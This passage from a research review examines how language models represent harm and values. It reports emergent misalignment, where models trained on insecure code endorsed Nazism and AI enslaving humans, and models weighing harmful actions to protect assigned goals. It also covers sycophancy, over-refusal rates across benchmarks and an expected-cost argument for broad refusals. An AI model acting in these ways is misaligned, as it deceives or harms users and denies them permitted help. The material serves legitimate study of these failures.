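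A good control would train 55 more probes on harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same Alpaca prompts. If those directions also collapsed into one, the collapse of the harm directions would be weak evidence about harm. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest this could happen, since unrelated concepts looked much more alike when they shared one set of neutral sentences.

### What remains with matched prompts

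In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a much better contrast. For each of CatQA's 11 main categories, they built 100 pairs of prompts, each matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. For example, one prompt asks for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis, and its partner asks for one to grow tomatoes. Another asks how to run a fake invoice scheme, and its partner asks how to set up a proper invoice process.

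For each category, they subtracted the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. They did the same for a mixed set to get a general harm direction, $v_g$. Then they removed the general part from each category's direction, $v_c$:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - \frac{v_c \cdot v_g}{v_g \cdot v_g}\,v_g.$$

If $v_g$ were (1, 0) and fraud's direction were (3, 1), the remainder would be (0, 1). Park and colleagues tested whether such remainders still represented harm by adding them to the activations for harmless requests in three models and asking each model whether the request could cause harm.

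The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content made the models answer yes far more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for the other five categories, including fraud and economic harm, had little or no effect. The order of effect sizes was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

So harm isn't a single direction in these models, at least for some categories, but for fraud the remainder seems mostly to represent the topic. One possible reason for this difference is that some topics are suspicious in themselves. Adding "pornography" to a harmless request may make it look harmful, whereas adding "invoices" doesn't. The remainders for hate and adult content might also represent topics, but ones that models associate with harm.

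Other studies also find some parts that are shared across harms and some that are specific to particular harms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that different types of harm depend on overlapping sets of model weights, and that these sets hardly overlap with the weights for a trivia task. *HarmThoughts* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of several harmful behaviours in models' written reasoning, such as producing harmful content and concealing it. Representing even one category may take several directions. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the signal for self-harm in a Gemma model was spread across many directions, and the main one rotated between early and late layers.

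None of these experiments tests whether a model groups harms as a published list does. Park and colleagues' prompts would allow such a test, because they include 20 prompt pairs for each of the 55 subcategories. A researcher could remove the general harm direction and check whether subcategories in the same category are more alike than those in different categories. Of the 1,485 possible pairs of subcategories, 110 fall within a single CatQA category. There are far more ways to regroup 55 subcategories than six moral foundations, so a permutation test could give a convincing answer. The comparison could also show whether financial fraud is closer to identity theft, which CatQA puts in another category, than to market manipulation.

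Ghosh and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they clustered embeddings of AILuminate's prompts. An algorithm formed 13 clusters, and GPT-4 named them. Two names, violent crimes and intellectual property, appeared twice, so the clusters can match at most 11 of AILuminate's 12 categories. The test was also easy, because suppliers had written each prompt for a particular category. The clusters reflect how an embedding model groups prompts, which may differ from how a chatbot groups harms.

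### Harmful is not the same as "to be refused"

Developers train assistants to refuse most of the requests on a harm list, so a direction that seems to represent harm might only represent that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the model's answer, after some formatting markers. Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the first token and by whether the model would refuse them at the second, where harmful requests that it accepted were grouped with harmless ones.

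They then steered the model along each direction as it processed a harmless request, and asked it whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is hard to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a natural way to begin a refusal. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues said that their refusal direction may only make the model produce words of refusal. The first result doesn't have this problem, because a model that was more inclined to refuse wouldn't be expected to answer "Certainly".

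Park and colleagues' results support the distinction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1% of the requests. Still, remainders that raised harmful judgments more also tended to cause more refusals, with a rank correlation across the 11 categories of between 0.81 and 0.94 in each model.

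Llorente-Saguer trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, with the final punctuation stripped, in models whose refusal direction others had removed and in the original models. The chance that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one differed by no more than 0.003 between the two versions, so the modified models retained the information about harm without the refusals.

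Llorente-Saguer also found an angle of about 73 degrees between the harm and refusal directions, which is close to perpendicular. The angle alone is weaker evidence because the two directions come from different tokens. In Gemma 3, the harm direction also differed by 73 degrees between the base model and the assistant.

A taxonomy built from refusals may differ from one built from judgments of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary between risk categories more than refusal directions do. If a researcher used refusal directions to group fraud, theft and hate, the three could look nearly identical even in a model that distinguishes them. The researcher would also misclassify requests that the model refuses without judging them harmful.

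### Putting harms on a scale

Harm lists group acts into categories but usually don't rate how bad each act is. For example, AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes both vandalism and labour trafficking. A model may rank harms by severity as well as group them, and researchers can recover that ranking from its choices between pairs of harms.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* does this for 18 harms in Qwen2.5 32B. For every pair of harms, the researchers asked the model which was more severe and recorded the probability of each answer. They then applied the formula Tim used to rank values, in which the gap between two items' strengths determines how often one is chosen over the other.

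Suppose the model rates an injury worse than a theft with probability 0.88, and a theft worse than a delay with probability 0.73. These ratings put the injury 2 units above the theft and the theft 1 unit above the delay. The formula predicts that the model will rate the injury worse than the delay with probability 0.95. If the measured probability were 0.6, a single scale wouldn't describe the model's judgments.

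For this model, a single scale works very well. The fitted order agreed with the model's preferred answer for 98% of the 153 pairs of harms. The researchers then tested whether the scale predicted different decisions, in which the model had to commit a harm or give up a goal. They scaled 14 goals by importance in the same way and modelled each decision as

$$D_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j,$$

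where $D_{ij}$ is how strongly the model favours committing harm $j$ to protect goal $i$, $G_i$ is the goal's importance and $H_j$ is the harm's severity.

| What the prediction used | Share of variation explained in unseen conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23% |
| Harm severity only | 30% |
| Both | 56% |
| Both, plus the harm's category | 59% |
| A separate effect for every goal and harm | 81% |

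Once the researchers accounted for how severe a harm was, knowing its category, such as deception or coercion, improved prediction by only 3 percentage points. Including separate effects for each goal and harm improved it by 25. For this kind of decision, broad categories therefore leave out much of what distinguishes one harm from another. The result comes from one model and from categories the researchers chose, so a different list might predict more.

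*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). A language model had written versions of prompts from AIR-Bench at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. The correlation between human ratings and intended levels was 0.59. People disagreed more about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

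Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, so people would probably agree more on a typical sample. But borderline cases are where a clear answer from a harm list matters most. An average of 50 could mean everyone finds a prompt moderately harmful, or half find it harmless and half appalling. In the second case, a model's single severity score can't match both groups.

Prompts that involved child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm received lower ones. This is consistent with the Qwen result, because category can influence how severe people think a harm is and still add little to a prediction that already includes severity. To compare the model with people directly, a researcher would have to give people the same 153 choices.

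Severity may also have more than one dimension. Kim and colleagues asked raters to score each prompt separately for how urgently it needed a response, its legal consequences and the harm to the person. Dangerous cooking advice might injure someone without any legal consequence, while denying someone the vote may be illegal but cause no immediate injury. The four raters' median scores on the overall harm scale ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, but they ranked the categories almost identically. It is therefore probably better to compare a model with people by how they rank harms than by the scores they give.

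Ma and colleagues compared harmful outputs from 23 models and found that severity also varied by category, in a different pattern for each model. One model's outputs were among the most harmful on financial scams but much milder on dehumanisation. The main comparison used only one subcategory for each of the 15 categories, so a model that scored high on scams might not score high on forgery or academic dishonesty.

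### Harm aimed at the model itself

Models also distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others, which harm lists usually don't. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for this distinction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They built a direction for pain by comparing sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences that shared only one feature with pain, such as fear or bodily sensation.

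They then measured 420 short conversations along this direction. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work repeatedly or tried to make it doubt itself. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average.

| Conversation | Average score on the pain direction |
|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 |
| Neutral | −0.35 |
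| The user's suffering | −0.60 |

Harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did in all 25 models, by an average of 1.03. The user's suffering scored higher on the directions for fear and negative emotion, so the models represented the user's distress along those directions instead.

Since word statistics explain much of the geometry of animals and emotions, Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure with four sets of fixed word vectors. The word vectors also separated sentences about pain from the others fairly well. But the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was only 0.06, 0.16 and 0.30 in three sets and −0.44 in the fourth, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gap. A model can also use word order and who is speaking, which an average of word vectors discards.

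Grammar could still be responsible, because the hostile messages were addressed to "you" and the suffering users wrote about "I". Praise and compassion addressed to "you" scored only −0.03, which makes this less likely. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the messages scored only about half as far above neutral conversations. Who was being insulted therefore mattered, but the hostile wording probably contributed too.

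The models may also be representing harm to whoever speaks next, since the researchers read the activations just before the model's reply. That would still distinguish harms by victim, but it need not involve any concept of the model itself. The results also don't establish that models feel pain, a question Tagliabue and colleagues leave open.

AILuminate, CatQA and HarmProfile have no category for harm to a model. HarmProfile's category for attacks on models covers attempts to get around their safeguards, and the likely victims of those are people. These lists classify harms mainly by act or topic, so insulting a user and insulting the model would both count as harassment, if they counted at all. Womick and colleagues' scheme classifies harms by victim, so it could separate the two if it added a fifth group for models.

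## Testing a taxonomy by how training on one value changes others

If a model treats two values as close, training it on one should also change how far it follows the other. Researchers can use this to test a taxonomy without relying on psychologists or harm lists. They predict which values will change together, train the model on one of them, and measure how far it follows the rest. Alignment generalization is the effect that training a model on one value has on how far it follows others. A taxonomy that predicted this effect would let a developer foresee a training run's side effects before paying for the run.

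### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They started from 211 rules in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and cut them to 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and offering harm-reduction advice. They dropped rules that a model would refuse to break, such as never helping with biological weapons, so the results provide little evidence about the most serious items on lists of harms.

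The experiments used four base models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion. Each training run covered one value and used one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 generated conversations in which an assistant acts on the value. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 4,000 pairs of responses and made the response that better fits the value more likely relative to the other. Public datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values, so the main comparison is limited to those, for a total of 392 trained models.

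To measure the effects on all 66 values, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios that each bring two values into conflict. In one, a gardener with a frost warning demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses, although the right answer depends on local conditions. Another model scored how well each response followed each value, which gave an average adherence between 0 and 1. If training on value $v_1$ changes adherence to value $v_2$ from $a$ to $a'$, the generalization score is

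$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5 because it removes half of the original value.

Training raised the target value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. It also had large effects on other values. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the target value, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18.

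### Which similarities predict the effects

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers:

- an embedding of its written description
- the difference between embeddings of responses that follow the value and responses that oppose it
- the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned on the first kind of response and one fine-tuned on the second
- a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of response
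- the direction in which DPO training would push the model's activations

Across all pairs of values, cosine similarity computed from written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalization scores. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45.

Embeddings of example responses did much better than embeddings of descriptions, even though both came from the same embedding model, so descriptions seem to leave out much of what matters. For example, "avoiding padding" and "not hedging on settled facts" both make answers shorter and blunter, though their descriptions may sound unrelated.

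In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they made from a model's responses when told to act out a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. They found that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model along these vectors. Liu and colleagues made a persona vector for each value from up to 1,000 responses of each kind, using the layer where the vector steered the model best. The choice of layer made little difference, except for the last layer in Qwen.

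A correlation of 0.45 is useful, but it means the similarities account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks (0.45² ≈ 0.2). Better examples may not help much. When Liu and colleagues built persona vectors from the DPO training pairs themselves, the predictions improved only slightly, and the gain could have been chance.

Cosine similarity is also limited because it is symmetric. It gives honesty and tact the same score in either order, but training on honesty might reduce tact more than training on tact reduces honesty. To find the best that a symmetric measure could do, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions of each pair and correlated these averages with the original scores, which gave a ceiling of 0.89.

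That ceiling makes the effects look more symmetric than they are, because half of each average is the score it is supposed to predict. If the scores in the two directions correlate at $r$ and vary equally, the ceiling for an ordinary correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

This ceiling is 0.71 even when the two directions are unrelated, and a ceiling of 0.89 implies that $r$ is only about 0.58. Asymmetry in how training on each value affects the other could help a researcher find which one is the parent. For example, training on honesty in general should improve feedback on creative work, whereas training only on such feedback might leave the rest of honesty unchanged.

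### Does the pattern come from the model or the data?

The best predictor of how training will affect one model is how the same training affected another. When any two models were trained with the same method, their generalization scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. A developer who had run the experiments on a small model could therefore use them to predict a larger model's results far better than by using persona vectors.

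But all the models also learned from the same examples. If the response pairs for "avoiding a preachy tone" also favoured less cautious answers, every model trained on them would become less cautious, however it grouped the two values. The training methods used different data, and the correlations across methods were 0.58 to 0.69, so much of the pattern remains when the examples change, though the scenarios and the judge stayed the same.

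Persona-vector similarities, measured from the models' activations, also correlated at an average of 0.84 across models and training methods. Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence for a shared value space, but the correlation might equally reflect word statistics in the text that the models have in common.

### ValueMap

Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to build a taxonomy called ValueMap. They took the 266 groups from the second-lowest level of the *Values in the Wild* tree and computed a persona vector for each in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. They then clustered the vectors with k-medoids, which works like k-means except that the centre of each cluster must be one of the items. With four clusters, they got:

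- attunement, which covers healthy relationships and users' emotional growth
- rigor, which covers careful reasoning, objectivity and good work
- stewardship, which covers the long-term welfare of society and consideration for third parties
- integrity, which covers professional norms and intellectual honesty

To compare taxonomies, they used the silhouette score, which measures how well items fit their clusters. Suppose a value's average distance is 0.2 to the other values in its cluster and 0.5 to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is the difference between these distances divided by the larger one, or (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. A taxonomy's score, $S$, is the average silhouette of all its values.

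Raw silhouettes also depend on how spread out the data are, so Liu and colleagues adjusted them for chance. They made 2,000 random groupings with the same cluster sizes and computed

$$S^* = \frac{S - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random groupings' scores. If a taxonomy scored 0.06 and random groupings averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04, its adjusted silhouette would be 2.

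In the final test, each of the 49 trained values was described by how training on it changed all 66 values. A good taxonomy should group together values whose training has similar effects.

| Taxonomy | How it groups values | Adjusted silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | Persona vectors, four clusters | 2.61 |
| LitmusValues | A language model assigns them to 16 preset categories | 1.62 |
| Values in the Wild | Embeddings of descriptions | 0.95 |

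ValueMap scored highest in all eight combinations of model and training method, although for Olmo 32B with DPO it beat LitmusValues by only 2.15 to 2.12. The test is fairly demanding, since ValueMap came from a different list of values and a model that wasn't among the four. But the adjusted silhouette counts standard deviations above chance, so it measures how unlikely a result is by chance, not how cleanly the clusters separate. A score of 0.95 is weak even by that standard, because about one random grouping in six would do as well if random scores follow a bell curve.

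The borders between the clusters are also unstable, even between models in which largely the same values are close together. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen 3 8B, the similarities between values correlated with Olmo's at 0.82, but the agreement between the two sets of clusters was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. One would expect this if values form a continuum, as Schwartz argued for human values.

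ValueMap isn't a hierarchy either, because its four clusters are flat. The researchers tried the average-distance algorithm that turns Schwartz's circle into a tree. Cutting its trees into two to eight clusters gave an average adjusted silhouette of 14.1 on the persona vectors themselves, compared with 25.5 for k-medoids. This is mild evidence that a tree doesn't suit these values.

### Training on several values at once

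Developers train models on many values together. Liu and colleagues defined the coherence of a list of values as the average cosine similarity between the values' persona vectors, and expected models to hold more firmly to coherent lists. They trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 lists of six values each. They then inserted a reply that violated the list into a conversation, as though the model had written it, and followed it with the user message "Tell me more."

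Models trained on more coherent lists returned to their values more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Coherence based on written descriptions had no clear relationship with robustness (0.12). Persona-vector coherence correlated with two other measures of robustness at 0.58 and 0.62.

One possible reason is that a coherent list, with its six similar values, provides more training on one kind of behaviour, since every list came with 12,000 response pairs. Training some models on 12,000 pairs for a single value would help test this. Even if coherence does help, choosing values only for their similarity would leave more of the model's conduct uncovered.

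### What training on insecure code reveals

The effects of training on one bad behaviour can spread much further than you would expect from a harm list. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws that it didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It praised Nazi ideology and wrote that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and adds new experiments.

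Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, compared with none from the original model. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the eight selected questions was about 50%.

AILuminate would put hacking and hate in separate categories, but the model's behaviour links them. Three comparisons help identify the link. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either, while those trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

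The models therefore seem to distinguish harming an unsuspecting user from helping a willing user to do harm. Harm lists that sort requests by topic don't make this distinction. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the assistant appears to have during training. The evidence from smaller models is less clear. Nadaf found that 1.8 to 5.2% of Qwen2.5 14B's responses were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as educational.

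### Why does it spread?

According to one explanation, the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and training on bad data makes it write as a malicious or reckless one. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared the activations. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, lay largely along the same few directions.

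Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This is strong causal evidence that the directions affect misalignment in this model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are responsible only for the spread of that behaviour.

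Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the damage spreads to whatever the model represents as similar to the training data. They measured how far the original model's activations on each of 822 prompts were from its average activations on the training prompts. The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear consistently when they told models to be evil or showed them evil examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

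Format also affects how far misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Betley and colleagues found higher rates of misalignment when they asked for answers in a format closer to the training data. A model's grouping of behaviours may therefore depend on the form of a request as well as its moral content.

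Li and colleagues also challenge the idea of a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

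Nadaf derived directions by giving descriptions of a speaker to a model without harmful training, while Li and colleagues derived theirs from the answers of models after such training. Both explanations could be right, because a model could have a general representation of reckless speakers that training activates most strongly on prompts like those in the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a common mechanism, because three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it compared.

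Part of the effect may also come from how researchers set up their datasets and tests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had reported after a little good training largely disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. A taxonomy needs separate measurements like these because a single misalignment rate can't show which behaviours changed together.

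### How far a behaviour spreads between topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured the same behaviour on others. For unsafe advice they trained on medicine or extreme sports, and tested topics such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the trained topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results approximately followed

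$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. A model with an unsafe medical advice rate of 84% would have an unsafe repair advice rate of 54%.

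Each pair of topics had its own line, which was much the same across models and most training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from the other models' lines, those lines typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Sycophancy was also about as frequent on new topics as on the trained one. It therefore seems to be a single behaviour in these models, while unsafe advice seems partly specific to each topic.

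Spread also depends on the training procedure. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope $\beta$ for repair advice was 0.63. It was 0.37 when they trained only the last three, although both runs started from the same models with the same concepts. A training experiment therefore doesn't measure a model's taxonomy alone. Two researchers could reach different conclusions about how close two behaviours are because they updated different layers.

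### Side effects of training on good traits

Training a model on some good behaviours can improve others as well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits broadly improved its results on a suite of more than 50 evaluations that differed from the training data. The model also became harder to steer towards harm with prompts.

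But training a model to have a trait that sounds good can also give it bad ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on conversations in which they had rewritten the assistant's answers to be warmer. On factual and medical questions, the chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

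Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and that models learn this association from human text. As a control, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that fine-tuning in general didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates.

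Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained models on a larger set of similar conversations, some with warm answers and some with the original ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell by 9 points with either version. They conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between chat data and factual tests. However, the original answers are a different control from cold answers, which are short and direct and may help on factual questions for that reason.

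A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is consistent with warmth having an effect. They trained three models on the same questions, with answers that were either all warm or in a tone suited to the topic. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm version of each model scored lower (0.27 versus 0.42, 0.22 versus 0.51, and 0.55 versus 0.62). But the answers suited to the topic included firm replies to mistaken users, so the gap may be due as much to firmness as to warmth.

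Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to induce 15 values in eight models by combining DPO with an instruction to express the value. Predictably, inducing creativity also led models to express innovation, and inducing justice led them to express fairness. Less predictably, models that had already been through post-training mostly expressed transparency and accountability when Arora and colleagues tried to make them deceptive. The prompts asked for texts on political issues, which probably made values such as fairness more common regardless of the training.

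Training for empathy, honesty or legality made the models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for violence or deception did. That might mean the models associate creativity with ignoring rules, but the creativity dataset had 30,779 response pairs and the violence dataset only 637, so the amount of training could explain the difference.

Training on each of the 15 values, including violence, also made the models' language more empathetic and validating on average. A side effect shared by every value may come from something common to the preference data rather than from a link between particular values. Arora and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals. Comparing the trained models with models trained on randomly chosen preference pairs from the same datasets would show how much of the change is due to the values.

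## Finding and correcting a mismatch

A model may group concepts differently from people without the difference affecting its behavior, and some apparent differences come from the method used to find them. A developer therefore needs to know which mismatches cause errors before retraining a model, especially since training on one value can change others.

### An audit in seven steps

There doesn't seem to be a standard procedure, but the weaknesses of the individual methods suggest this one:

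1. Write down the labels and choose the people whose judgments will serve as the comparison, before looking at any results from the model.
2. Recover the model's grouping by two unrelated methods, such as separate yes-or-no questions and directions in the activations, with controls for base rates.
3. Keep only the disagreements with people that both methods show.
4. For each one, write down an error that the model should make if the disagreement is real.
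5. Look for that error on new cases.
6. Retrain the model, or change it in some other way.
7. Recover the grouping again, and repeat the behavioural tests on cases that the training didn't use.

The third step removes most false alarms. On CatQA's 1,485 pairs of harms, a method that wrongly reports a mismatch 5% of the time raises about 74 false alarms. Two methods with independent errors would agree on only about four. Their errors won't be fully independent, because word statistics affect both a model's answers and its activations, so the behavioural test guards against the remaining false alarms. The third step also misses more real mismatches. If each method detects 60% of them, the two together confirm only 36%.

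The request "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a running program written in the programming language Python. Suppose people group this request with restarting a computer, while both methods place it near violence. The developer could predict that the model will refuse it, along with requests to explain how to "shoot a portrait" or "execute a script". If the model answers all three, the mismatch may be real, but it isn't causing refusals.

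Nobody appears to have published the whole sequence. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, come closest. They measured how similarly a model treats harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming, and linked this similarity to refusals. They then trained the model to separate the two kinds, tested it on four benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, and measured the similarity again. But they took the labels "harmful" and "harmless" from existing datasets instead of choosing a group of people to compare the model with, and they used only one measure of similarity.

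### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and several benchmarks measure it. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to sound alarming. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 that language models generated and checked. FalseReject is newer and harder. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on these and other benchmarks in August 2026, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. HarmBench, in the last column, contains harmful requests, so a high refusal rate there is good.

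| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, counting blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
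| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

The second row shows why an audit has to identify what produced each refusal. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before Opus 5 finishes an answer. This classifier accounts for 74% of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, and those refusals are not evidence of how Opus 5 itself groups harms.

The choice of prompts matters even more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Opus 5, without the classifier, refused 0.09% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages. On FalseReject, the same model refused 15.7%. Both figures can be right, because FalseReject is deliberately difficult. Its compilers also decided which requests count as harmless, so some refusals may reflect disagreement with their labels.

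Counting refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" adds another error. Across all of Jordan's prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. The method undercounted refusals for Opus 5, giving 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%.

A low over-refusal rate means little if the model also answers harmful requests. If blocked requests count as refusals for Opus 5, the six models' rankings on OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench have a correlation of 0.89, so the models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found no such link among 21 open models, most of them older. The correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03. Qwen2.5 7B had low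 rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while the Indian model Airavata had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Part of the difference between the two findings comes from measuring unsafe answers instead of refusals, since a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it. But the open models show that a developer can sometimes reduce both errors at once.

Newer tests tend to report both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public benchmarks with a new test of whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

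### Does over-refusal mean the category is too wide?

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process may have misclassified the request as violent. It may also have classified the request correctly and refused anyway, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately. Asking the model whether the request could cause harm helps distinguish these cases. If the model answers no but still refuses, redefining the harm category is unlikely to help.

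Developers also draw some categories too widely on purpose. If $p$ is the chance that a request leads to harm, $C_h$ the cost of helping with a harmful request and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusing has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}.$$

If wrongly helping is 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the developer should have the model refuse any request with more than a one in a thousand chance of causing harm. Nearly all the requests it refuses could then be harmless, even if it makes no mistake about what counts as harm.

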